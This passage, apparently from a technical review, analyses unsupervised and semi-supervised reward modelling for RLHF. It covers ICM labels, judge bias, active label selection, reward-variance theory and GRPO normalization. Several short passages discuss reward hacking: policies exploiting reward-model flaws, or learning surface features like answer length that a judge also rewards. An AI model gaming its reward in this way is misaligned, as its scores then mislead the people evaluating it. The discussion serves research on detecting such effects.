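The revision reports that reinforcement learning was faster against the unsupervised reward model, for example 2.5 times as fast on Chat and Chat Hard, but it doesn't define speed. This most naturally means that one policy needed 2.5 times as many episodes as the other to reach the same score from the judge. But it could also be a ratio of early slopes, or of the improvements after a fixed number of episodes, and these can give quite different numbers for the same pair of runs.

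Invented learning curves show how much this matters. Suppose that a policy's improvement after n episodes is

ceiling × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where the ceiling is the most it can ever gain and τ sets the pace. The fast policy has τ = 40,000 and the slow ones have τ = 100,000.

| Episodes | Fast, ceiling 10 | Slow, ceiling 10 | Slow, ceiling 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
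| 250,000 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 |

The second policy needs 2.5 times as many episodes as the first to reach any given score. The first policy's gain is about 2.2 times the second's after 20,000 episodes, but only 9% larger after 250,000. The third policy learns as slowly as the second but can improve further, so it trails the first for about 170,000 episodes and then overtakes it.

In the real runs, a faster start did not always lead to a better final result. On chat, the policy trained against the unsupervised reward model improved faster and finished ahead. Averaged over all categories, its early lead had disappeared by 250,000 episodes. It finished behind in mathematics and code, but the researchers give no separate speeds for those two, so it's unclear whether it led early or trailed throughout.

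This is also a reason to be careful with the Haiku result. A comparison after only 20,000 episodes mostly measures which assistant learns faster. If the unsupervised reward model sped up training there too, the 60% win rate could partly or entirely reflect an early lead that longer training would have erased. The second experiment, which ran for 12.5 times as many episodes, is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because it used a different model and far fewer preference pairs.

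Training settings could also affect the speed. Doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect on the training objective as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty, so a policy can move faster because its reward model uses a larger scale. The researchers don't report the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the penalty, or whether they put the two reward models' scores on a common scale.

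### The judge is another reward model

In both experiments, the final comparison relied on a production reward model at Anthropic. Neither version reports a human evaluation of the assistants. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because the question is whether a reward model without human labels can produce an assistant that people would find as good.

The Opus judge was separate from the reward models used in training, so it would have given low scores to answers that exploited flaws found only in a policy's own reward model. In the comments on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, one reader worried that overconfident scores would make reward hacking worse. A researcher replied that hacking usually comes from a reward model rating bad answers above good ones, and that multiplying its scores by a constant shouldn't add to the problem. On that view, the errors to worry about here are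 bad answers that both the training reward model and the judge score highly, since the judge can't reveal them.

Suppose, for example, that the judge adds half a point for every extra hundred words, and one assistant has learned to write answers 200 words longer than the other's. That assistant gets an extra point for length, so if the two tie, it is one point worse on everything else. Wen and colleagues report no answer lengths and no comparison with length held constant.

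Unsupervised methods do pick up on length. One task in Canavan and colleagues' stress test, described in a blog post, required a model to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Several unsupervised methods did poorly even when the two kinds were equally common, partly because features such as answer length stood out more than safety did. The researchers tested prompting and simple probes of a model's internal activity, not fine-tuned reward models, so the results don't carry over directly. Still, they warn that standard preference datasets probably make such methods look better than they are. A judge with the same biases would add to the problem.

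The judges may have favoured the human-supervised assistants, although the direction of any bias is unclear. The judges were production reward models, and the baselines learned from production labels. If the labels came from the same labelling teams and instructions, the judge and the baseline's reward model would have learned similar standards. Some overlap seems likely in the first experiment, because the baseline used data from Claude 3.5 Haiku's training and the judge came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If that overlap did bias the judge, the unsupervised assistant's 60% win rate understates its performance. The same bias could also explain part of the split in the second experiment, if the judge learned its standards for mathematics and code from the same kind of human labels as the baseline did.

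But the judges may also have learned partly from labels that a model made, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI method. The researchers don't disclose what the judges trained on. If the judges' safety labels came from a Claude model applying written principles, those labels would resemble the unsupervised ones, which came from a Claude model applying one written sentence. Safety is also one of the two areas where the unsupervised assistant did better.

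For mathematics and code, the researchers could have counted correct answers and passed tests instead of using this kind of judge. That would have shown whether the unsupervised assistant solves fewer problems or only writes solutions that the judge scores lower. Chat and safety have no equivalent measure, so the obvious check there would be a blind comparison by people.

### Attempts to repeat the result on open models

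Claude's base models, Anthropic's preference data and the judges are private, so outsiders can't rerun either experiment. Most follow-up work on open models covers only labelling. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't train any assistants. A community project, *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), trained small models on ICM's labels, but without a reward model.

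*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) is the closest repeat of the Haiku experiment, though on a narrower subject. It used data from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". The researchers labelled 4,000 examples with ICM and used them to train an initial reward model based on Mistral, an open model. That reward model labelled the remaining examples in a set of about 199,000, and the researchers trained the final reward model on the whole set. They trained a second reward model by the same process with human labels.

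The unsupervised reward model agreed with the held-out human judgements 71.3–75.4% of the time, close to the human-supervised model's rate but not above it. After 10,000 episodes, the policy trained against the unsupervised model won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained against the human-supervised one. This appears to be a bigger win than Anthropic's. Oddly, as with the Chat Hard result, the reward model that was no better at matching human labels produced the higher-rated policy.

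Alizadeh and colleagues don't identify the judge, so the 71.7% is hard to interpret. It would be real evidence of a better assistant if people or an unrelated model did the judging, but if the unsupervised reward model did, it would mostly show that a policy gets good scores from the reward model that trained it. They also don't report the number of comparisons or any repeat runs. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, half the length of even the short Haiku experiment, so a policy that only improved faster early on could again look like the better assistant.

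The reward model was also less accurate than earlier results in the same paper would suggest. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate on a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank claims with every model tested, and fine-tuning on those labels raised accuracy slightly. The larger run used about a hundred times as much data but ended several points lower. The tasks may differ, since the sample task is to judge whether a single claim is true, while the reward model is supposed to choose between two responses. Or the initial reward model, which labeled the other 195,000 examples, may have made more mistakes than ICM. The Haiku experiment labeled its data the same way, and an even smaller share of its labels came from ICM itself.

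## How many human labels can self-labelling replace?

Wen and colleagues trained eight reward models, each on either 512 or 5,000 preference pairs. The results show roughly how many human labels ICM can replace. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 ICM labels produced a better reward model than 512 human labels but a worse one than 5,000 human labels. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, 5,000 ICM labels produced a reward model at least as good as 5,000 human labels did. The percentages in the first two rows are average accuracies on RewardBench.

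| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 512 ICM labels | 63% | 74% |
| 5,000 ICM labels | 69% | 79% |
| 5,000 ICM labels against 512 human labels | ICM ahead by 15.2% | ICM ahead by 6% |
| 5,000 ICM labels against 5,000 human labels | ICM slightly ahead | ICM behind |

Wen and colleagues don't say whether the leads of 15.2% and 6% are percentage points or relative gains. Haiku's accuracy with 512 human labels would be about 54% if they are percentage points and 60% if they are relative gains. Either way, with 512 pairs each, ICM was ahead of human labels for Haiku and about level with them for Sonnet.

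Using ten times as many pairs raised the accuracy of the ICM reward models by five or six points, about half the gain from switching from Haiku to Sonnet. The researchers expect the lead over 512 human labels to keep growing, because unlabelled pairs are practically unlimited. This is doubtful, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that most self-labelling methods did not improve between about 2,000 and 30,000 examples.

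The comparison with 512 labels also understates what a developer could do with them. The human-supervised reward model was trained only on the 512 labelled pairs, but a developer who also had the other 4,488 pairs could train on all 5,000.

### Why the stronger model gained more from human labels

Sonnet's advantage with 5,000 human labels was largest on Chat Hard and the hard mathematics test, the two sets where it reached 66%. Sonnet probably had much of the ability already, and the human labels brought it out where ICM's labels didn't. A simpler explanation is that the human labels added knowledge, which ICM's labels can't do, but 5,000 comparisons are very few for teaching a model to check mathematics from scratch. Haiku also trained on 5,000 human labels and did not reach 66%, so the labels were not enough by themselves. If Sonnet did already have much of the ability, self-labelling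 can't use everything a model knows, because some of that knowledge doesn't show up in the model's own predictions.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, ICM's lead over 512 human labels shrank from Haiku to Sonnet, and its slight lead over 5,000 became a deficit. These results go against their expectation that self-labelling will beat human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the task.

Both could be true if the value of human labels first rises with a model's ability and then falls. A weak model can't learn much from careful labels, a stronger one can, and a model that judges better than its labellers would start learning their mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested one task at that last stage, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on ICM's labels about 80%. However, later runs of the official code did not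 reproduce ICM's accuracy on that dataset. The task also has a factual answer, whereas human opinion partly defines which chat reply is better, so it is less clear what superhuman judgement would mean for chat. The experiment used only two Claude models, so it can't show whether there is a turning point, or where.

### Semi-supervised training

Semi-supervised methods train on a few labelled pairs and many unlabelled ones. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the labelled pairs and then had it label the rest. They added the pairs it labelled with at least 80% confidence to the training data for the next round. Without such a threshold, the model would only learn to repeat its own predictions.

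Their largest model, Llama 3 8B, started with about 44,000 labels, a sixteenth of a collection of 700,000 pairs. The table shows its RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth of the labels | 96.1 | 40.8 | 62.4 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| The same, after three rounds of self-training | 98.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 84.2 |
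| All the labels | 98.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between training on a sixteenth of the labels and training on all of them. The largest remaining shortfall was on Chat Hard, one of the two sets where human labels helped Sonnet most. Gemma 2B, a smaller model, started with a quarter of the labels and closed 76% of its gap. Even with all the labels, it scored only 37.5% on Chat Hard. He and colleagues explain that the Chat category favours longer answers and Chat Hard shorter ones, and that a small model has trouble learning both. Haiku may have had a similar problem.

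These savings are not purely in human labels, because both models had already been instruction-tuned and the collection includes UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model judged the answers.

Later work reports larger savings for training policies. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, trained policies directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With 1% of UltraFeedback, their method beat strong baselines that used 10%. It also learned from a large set of single answers, which it sorted into good and bad using a score threshold fitted to the labelled pairs. Those answers came from data made for supervised fine-tuning, which can contain a lot of expert knowledge, so the 1% figure may leave out some of the human work involved. For reasoning problems, *TraPO* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with 10%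 of the labelled data came close to fully supervised training.

Sorting single answers requires scores that are comparable across prompts, but Bradley–Terry training only determines the differences between scores within a prompt. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by subtracting each pair's mean score from both of its scores. The paper uses this method to train reward models for individual users, who rarely label enough comparisons on their own.

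### Using human labels to correct a machine's mistakes

Self-training has trouble with a model's confident mistakes. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used human labels to correct them. They had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. If the reward model still disagreed with a label after training on it, or barely agreed, the label was likely to be wrong. The method automatically flipped the labels the reward model disagreed with most and sent the next most doubtful ones to people. They trained the next reward model on several copies of each human-labelled pair, along with pairs whose machine labels looked reliable.

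Human labels for 6% of the pairs in a dataset of assistant replies raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. Labels for 7% of the pairs in a dataset of summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues consider these results comparable to labelling every pair by hand. When they ran five rounds of the procedure without human labels, accuracy rose by less than one point on either dataset.

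Self-training gained 15 points in He et al., but it started from the dataset's own labels, and the model had only begun to learn from them. GPT-4o's mistakes, like ICM's, were probably systematic, and a reward model trained on them would learn the same patterns.

The accuracies near 90% in this experiment are surprisingly high for human preferences, since the labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The experiment's labels may have been unusually consistent, and a few corrections might achieve less with noisier labels.

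*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and machine labelling on a much larger scale. Its developers collected 40 million public preference pairs and curated them in two stages.

The first stage had eight rounds. People verified a "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The developers trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair the model got wrong, the pipeline fetched up to eight similar pairs for labelling, and fewer where the model was right but unsure. The second stage used no human labour. The developers trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone. They kept a pair from the remaining pool only if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges.

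The result was 26 million pairs, of which people had verified fewer than 500,000, or under 2%. The number verified may be much lower, since the developers report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

This small share made a large difference. In an early version of the pipeline, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 72 without curation, 74 with curation by machines alone, and 79 with human guidance. It was 83 when the developers also flipped the labels of rejected pairs and trained on those. The machine labels came from prompted assistants, not ICM, so the comparison doesn't show how ICM would have done.

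Human labels were more useful when annotators had more help making them. In a one-round test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and language models to help check facts and code. Self-labelling could therefore replace many quick human judgements and still improve the reward model less than a smaller number of careful ones.

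### Choosing which comparisons to label

If people label comparisons while the policy is training, the developer can choose the most informative ones. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer in each pair a labeller would choose, and the algorithm selects the pair on which their predictions vary most for labelling. For a prompt about whether a comment is positive or negative, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would reveal almost nothing, but one between "positive" and "Neutral" would be informative.

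Training with fewer than 20,000 choices matched a conventional run that used 200,000 and drew all its comparisons from the starting policy. Part of the reduction came from updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, which beat the conventional run even when the algorithm picked pairs at random.

The researchers also project that a million choices would match a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. To get this figure, they fitted the curve

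win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. For the projection to hold, the conventional method's curve would have to remain accurate up to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as the experiment had training prompts. The tenfold saving is much better supported.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated all the human choices in this experiment, and it also judged the finished policies. Its choices included random variation, but they all came from one consistent set of scores. Real labellers differ from one another in their standards, so an algorithm that looks for uncertain pairs might use many of its label requests on pairs where people simply disagree.

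Choosing uncertain pairs doesn't always help. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several selection rules on answers from 30 language models, with another language model as the labeller. When they trained policies directly on the comparisons, picking the most uncertain pairs worked worse than picking at random. Two new rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality worked much better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules were better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones.

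The savings were much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection. Random selection already worked well. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit more from varied comparisons than from large differences in quality. This is plausible because a reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, including answers that are close in quality.

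One rule used no labels and treated answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Policies trained on these pairs gained 13.7 points on average, compared with 4.6 for random pairs with labels. Reward models trained on them gained 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for the labelled random pairs. Label-free data that works well for training a policy directly can therefore produce a poor reward model, perhaps because comparing the same two models every time mostly teaches the reward model to recognize their styles.

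### The cost of labels and computation

The price of a human label varies widely. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 estimate that each pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Lee and colleagues cite figures from earlier work of $10 to $30 and 5 to 10 minutes per expert comparison. At those rates, 5,000 labels would cost $500 to $3,500 from ordinary annotators and $50,000 to $150,000 from experts. Wen and colleagues don't report what their production labels cost. Self-labelling would save the most money on comparisons that need experts, but these probably include difficult mathematics, where ICM did badly.

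ICM also costs money to run. With five folds, each round of the scalable version takes as much training as five passes over the full dataset. The original search can be expensive even for short examples. Shrivastava and colleagues used four processors to label 256 items. Assuming each processor rents for $3 an hour, every hour adds about 5 cents to the cost of each label. After a few hours, the labels would cost as much as the cheaper human ones.

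According to Skywork-Reward-V2, labels made by language models with human examples often cost 10 to 100 times less than full human annotation. The paper gives the example of a $50,000 budget, assuming $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided machine label and $0.01 for an automatic check. It spends half on 50,000 human labels and half on 500,000 machine labels plus several million checks, but the machine labels alone would use up the second half. Splitting that half evenly between machine labels and checks would pay for 250,000 labels and 1.25 million checks, still more than a million pairs in total.

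Active selection can save labels without using more computation to generate answers. Asghari and colleagues' method generates 32 answers for every choice, 16 for the prompt that gets a label and 16 for another prompt used only to train the policy, or about 640,000 answers for 20,000 choices. The conventional method generates about four per choice, or 800,000 for 200,000 choices. Melikidze and colleagues' method uses more computation to generate answers, because 30 models answer every prompt and only two of the answers go to the labeller. They describe its benefit as a saving in annotation, not in computation.

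## Why does reinforcement learning go faster against some reward models?

A policy can learn at very different speeds from two reward models that rank answers about equally well, because each update depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this effect for reward models in general. The theory may partly explain why reinforcement learning on chat was 2.5 times as fast against Wen and colleagues' unsupervised reward model.

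### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues assume that there is a ground truth reward, a score that captures what people actually want, and that a reward model approximates it. The accuracy of a reward model is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as the ground truth. Its reward variance on a prompt x is

Var(x) = Σ π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − m(x))²

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and m(x) is the average score of the policy's answers. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy.

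Accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks answers correctly, so it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Variance does depend on those gaps, whether or not the ranking is right. It also depends on the policy, since a gap between two answers adds little to the variance if the policy almost never produces one of them.

### Three answers and two reward models

Suppose a policy chooses among three answers, and each has its own logit, the adjustable number that determines its probability. In this simple case, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

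π(y) · (r(y) − m)

which is the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The table applies this to two invented reward models.

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Model A's scores | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.00024 |
| Step under model A | −0.0070 | +0.0018 | +0.0052 | |
| Model B's scores | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
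| Step under model B | −0.240 | +0.156 | +0.084 | |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B ranks the middle answer above the best one, yet training against it raises the logit of the best answer 16 times as fast as training against Model A.

If the true qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1, the policy's average quality starts at 0.35 and at first rises 30 times as fast under B as under A. It reaches 0.56 after about 10 units of training time under B and about 100 under A. After that, quality under B falls back towards 0.5, because B wrongly scores the middle answer highest and the policy shifts towards that answer. Under A, quality keeps rising towards 1.

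Some reward model errors speed up training. If a reward model gave the middle answer 0 instead of its true 0.5, the logit of the best answer would rise at a rate of 0.16 instead of 0.13. Shang and colleagues prove that the benefit can be very large when the policy rarely writes the best answer. With exact scores, the policy can first shift nearly all of its probability to a mediocre but much more probable answer, and then take a long time to shift it to the best one. Scoring the mediocre answer low prevents this delay.

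They saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two writing constraints at once. When each constraint earned half the reward and one was much easier, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one, while an all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. In other cases splitting the reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither design is always faster.

### The theorem and its assumptions

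Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. Let t be the time the policy needs to raise its average reward on a prompt by a given amount. Then

t ≥ C / V^(1/3)

where V is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to improvement in the ground truth reward as well as in the reward model's own score.

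The proof starts from the fact that the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, shrinks as the variance does. It then shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so a small gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

Because of the cube root, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time only tenfold. When every answer has its own logit, as in the example, the minimum time is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so it is 31 times as long for model A as for model B.

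The theorem assumes bounded rewards and a policy that turns logits into probabilities with a softmax. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a few sampled answers. C is not a true constant, since a network's outputs could become more responsive during training and weaken the bound. The theorem guarantees slow progress when variance is low, but doesn't rule it out when variance is high.

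A second theorem covers policies with a separate logit for each answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow because the gaps between its rewards are tiny. There is also one that orders nearly every pair wrong but works quickly because it scores a single good answer far above the rest. Both reward models are built for the proof, so they show that accuracy can't guarantee speed, not that accurate reward models tend to be slow.

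### What happened in real training runs

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model they first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by shrinking ArmoRM's scores 1,000-fold on half the prompts, which preserves every ranking but removes almost all the spread in scores on those prompts.

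To compare the reward models fairly, they rescaled each model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance in the table is the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't train the policy to favor one answer to a prompt over another.

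| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own answers on 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| On 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| On 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| On 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| On 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

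They trained policies against each model three times using RLOO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. Training against the shrunken ArmoRM raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models. Early on, one of the learned models raised it more than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM also supplied the ground truth reward. With longer training against the learned models, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

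Across the six reward models, the gain in ground truth reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. These correlations rest on only six points, and the shrunken ArmoRM, which had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, probably accounts for much of the negative one. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares. In four other setups with the smaller Pythia-1B, variance correlated with the ground truth gain at only 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in all four, at 0.29 to 0.89.

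Variance predicted the rise in each reward model's own score much better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98. Part of this correlation is automatic, because when a reward model's scores for a prompt are far apart, moving from an average answer to a good one adds more points.

### The same reward model with different policies

A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and one reward model rewards only the first and another rewards only the second. A policy that almost never writes the second answer will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second.

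Razin and colleagues also trained six starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families against four public reward models. For each of the three policies with about a billion parameters, a different reward model produced the largest ground truth gain, although one of those leads was within the margin of error. The fourth reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with all six policies and always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it never produced the largest ground truth gain. It was also the least accurate on the policies' answers.

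A reward model's variance can differ a lot between policies. For RM-Tulu-V2-8B, it was 0.60 with a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 0.30 with Meta's instruction-tuned version, perhaps because the instruction-tuned model's answers to a prompt are more alike. Variance measured on small open models is therefore weak evidence of the variance that Wen and colleagues' reward models had for Claude 4 Sonnet.

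### What changes when the algorithm divides by the spread

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is the plain gradient divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. Doing the same in the three-answer example gives these steps:

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Initial rise in true quality |
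|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.448 | +0.115 | +0.333 | 0.127 |
| Model B | −0.499 | +0.324 | +0.175 | 0.125 |

Model B's thirtyfold lead is gone, so nearly all of it came from a difference in scale. The remaining differences come from the shape of the scores, and training against model A now raises the probability of the best answer fastest.

Adam, the optimizer that Razin and colleagues used, also cancels most of the effect of scaling all prompts' rewards by the same factor. It wouldn't cancel the effect of shrinking ArmoRM's scores on only half of the prompts, but GRPO largely would, because it rescales the rewards for each prompt separately. Razin and colleagues don't report a GRPO run with the shrunken ArmoRM, so their most striking result may depend on the algorithm.

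They used GRPO with the four public reward models and three of the starting policies. Training against RM-Gemma-2B again produced the largest increase in the reward model's own score. With Pythia-1B, however, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest ground truth gain, 0.131 compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others.

Reward model scores are noisy, so two equally good answers can get slightly different scores because of their wording. If such differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, model A will put the middle answer above the best one about 24% of the time, while model B will still clearly separate the worst answer from the other two. Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies this noise along with the real differences. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying all the scores by a constant could amplify noise in the estimated gradient, though this scaling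 didn't change the trends in their preliminary tests.

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores, which magnifies small differences. When all the answers in a group get the same score, there are no differences to magnify. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with DAPO, which skips such groups, and Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. This can help a policy learn hard problems, but training no longer directly maximizes the average success rate.

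In experiments by Ge and colleagues, the division helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics. After 300 iterations, the model trained with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. The division made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems.

**The KL penalty.** With this penalty, the scale of the scores affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

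π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

With β = 0.05, as in Razin and colleagues' runs, the policy in the example would settle at a true quality of 0.48 under model A and 0.54 under model B. Model A is perfectly accurate, but it would give the worse result even with unlimited training because its reward gaps are too small to outweigh the penalty.

GRPO usually applies the penalty separately, after dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. For model A, whose standard deviation is 0.0156, this division changes the balance between reward and penalty as much as lowering β from 0.05 to about 0.0008. The policy can then follow A's scores almost freely, which is good if the tiny gaps between them reflect quality and bad if they are noise.

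Changing the relative spacing of the scores can still help under GRPO. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) widened the spread within each group of eight answers without changing the weighted average or reversing the order of any pair. Their method leaves at most three distinct scores per group. With limits of 0 and 1, it would turn model A's scores into 0, 0.98 and 1, which nearly erases the difference between the middle and best answers. With each of two reward models, a Pythia policy trained on the adjusted scores reached higher ArmoRM scores in the same number of steps. GRPO would have cancelled a uniform stretch, so the gain must have come from the new spacing. It is less clear why the new spacing helped, since it leaves the initial rise in quality at about 0.127 in the three-answer example.

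### Why might an unsupervised reward model be faster?

Wen and colleagues don't report the reward variance of either reward model, and nobody appears to have tested why training went faster against the unsupervised one. The three explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one could be right.

A reward model trained on ICM's labels might spread its scores more widely, because ICM searches for labels that a model can easily predict. The more predictable the labels are, the larger the score gap that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. If people pick the better of two answers 84% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.84 / 0.16), or about 1.7 points. If the labels follow a pattern that the reward model can predict 98% of the time, the best gap is about 3.9 points. The difference in spread would probably be largest on chat, where people disagree most, and smaller in mathematics,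 which would fit the reported speed-up on chat.

Researchers could test this by having both reward models score the same answers from the starting policy, putting the scores on a common scale, and comparing the reward variance in each category. They could then repeat the reinforcement learning with each score replaced by its rank within its group, which gives both models the same spread unless there are ties. If the difference in speed disappeared, the difference in spread would be the likely cause.

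A base model's labels may follow features that the policy already represents more closely than human labels do. In a real network, raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Shang and colleagues show, for a simplified policy, that the size of this side effect depends on how similarly the policy represents the answers. Updates reinforce one another if the high-scoring answers share features that the policy already represents, but they partly cancel if the reward model gives different scores to answers that the policy represents similarly. Both reward models and both policies started from Claude 4 Sonnet, so any such advantage would have to come from the labels.

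The closest evidence is the control in which ICM's labels beat equally accurate labels with random errors, but it tested prompting, not how fast a policy improves, and human mistakes aren't random. A more direct test would measure whether gradients from different prompts point in more similar directions under the unsupervised reward model. Ge and colleagues measured gradient similarity during GRPO training and found that the gradients were nearly unrelated at first and became more coupled later. Another test would be to train a policy from an unrelated model family, which should shrink the speed advantage.

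**Surface features that are easy to learn.** A policy can learn to write longer answers, add headings or sound more polite after few updates, and the change carries over to almost every prompt. Learning to check facts is much harder. A reward model that relies on surface features could therefore produce quick early gains, and Canavan and colleagues found that several unsupervised methods pick up on length. However, the Opus judge would have to reward the same features for this explanation to hold, because the policy trained against the unsupervised reward model was still ahead on chat at the end of training.

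Gradient measurements couldn't separate this explanation from the previous one, because a policy represents length well too. Researchers would need to check how strongly each reward model's scores depend on length and formatting, track how length and formatting change during training, and have people compare answers of similar length from the two policies. If the early lead disappeared in that comparison, surface features would be the better explanation.

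Measuring variance and length requires no new reinforcement learning. For a first look, it would be enough to score ten answers to each of 500 prompts with both reward models, as Razin and colleagues did with theirs. Outsiders could do the same with a similar pair of reward models trained on an open model.

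## Can ordinary web text train a reward model for mathematics?

Reward-based scaling needs only text, which it cuts into openings and continuations, whereas ICM and its simpler alternatives need pairs of answers to label. Fan and colleagues introduced the method in February 2026. The resulting reward models help with mathematics, but in the most striking reinforcement-learning result, the network behind the reward model produced most of the improvement before it had any reward training.

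### Turning web pages into comparisons

Fan and colleagues joined pages of mathematical web text into one long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk are the prompt, and the remaining 1,024 are the chosen answer. The rejected answers for a prompt are the chosen answers from the other chunks in the same training batch. A batch of 32 chunks therefore has 32 prompts with 31 rejected answers each, or 992 comparisons, while a batch of 8 has only 56.

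The two datasets on Hugging Face's *reward-scaling* page have about 7,000 chunks each, or 11 million tokens. One pass in batches of 32 gives roughly 220,000 comparisons, but they all reuse the same 7,000 texts. The network must also score 1,024 combinations of opening and continuation per batch, so larger batches take more computation.

If s(pᵢ, rⱼ) is the score of continuation j after opening i, the loss is the average, over all openings i and all wrong continuations j, of

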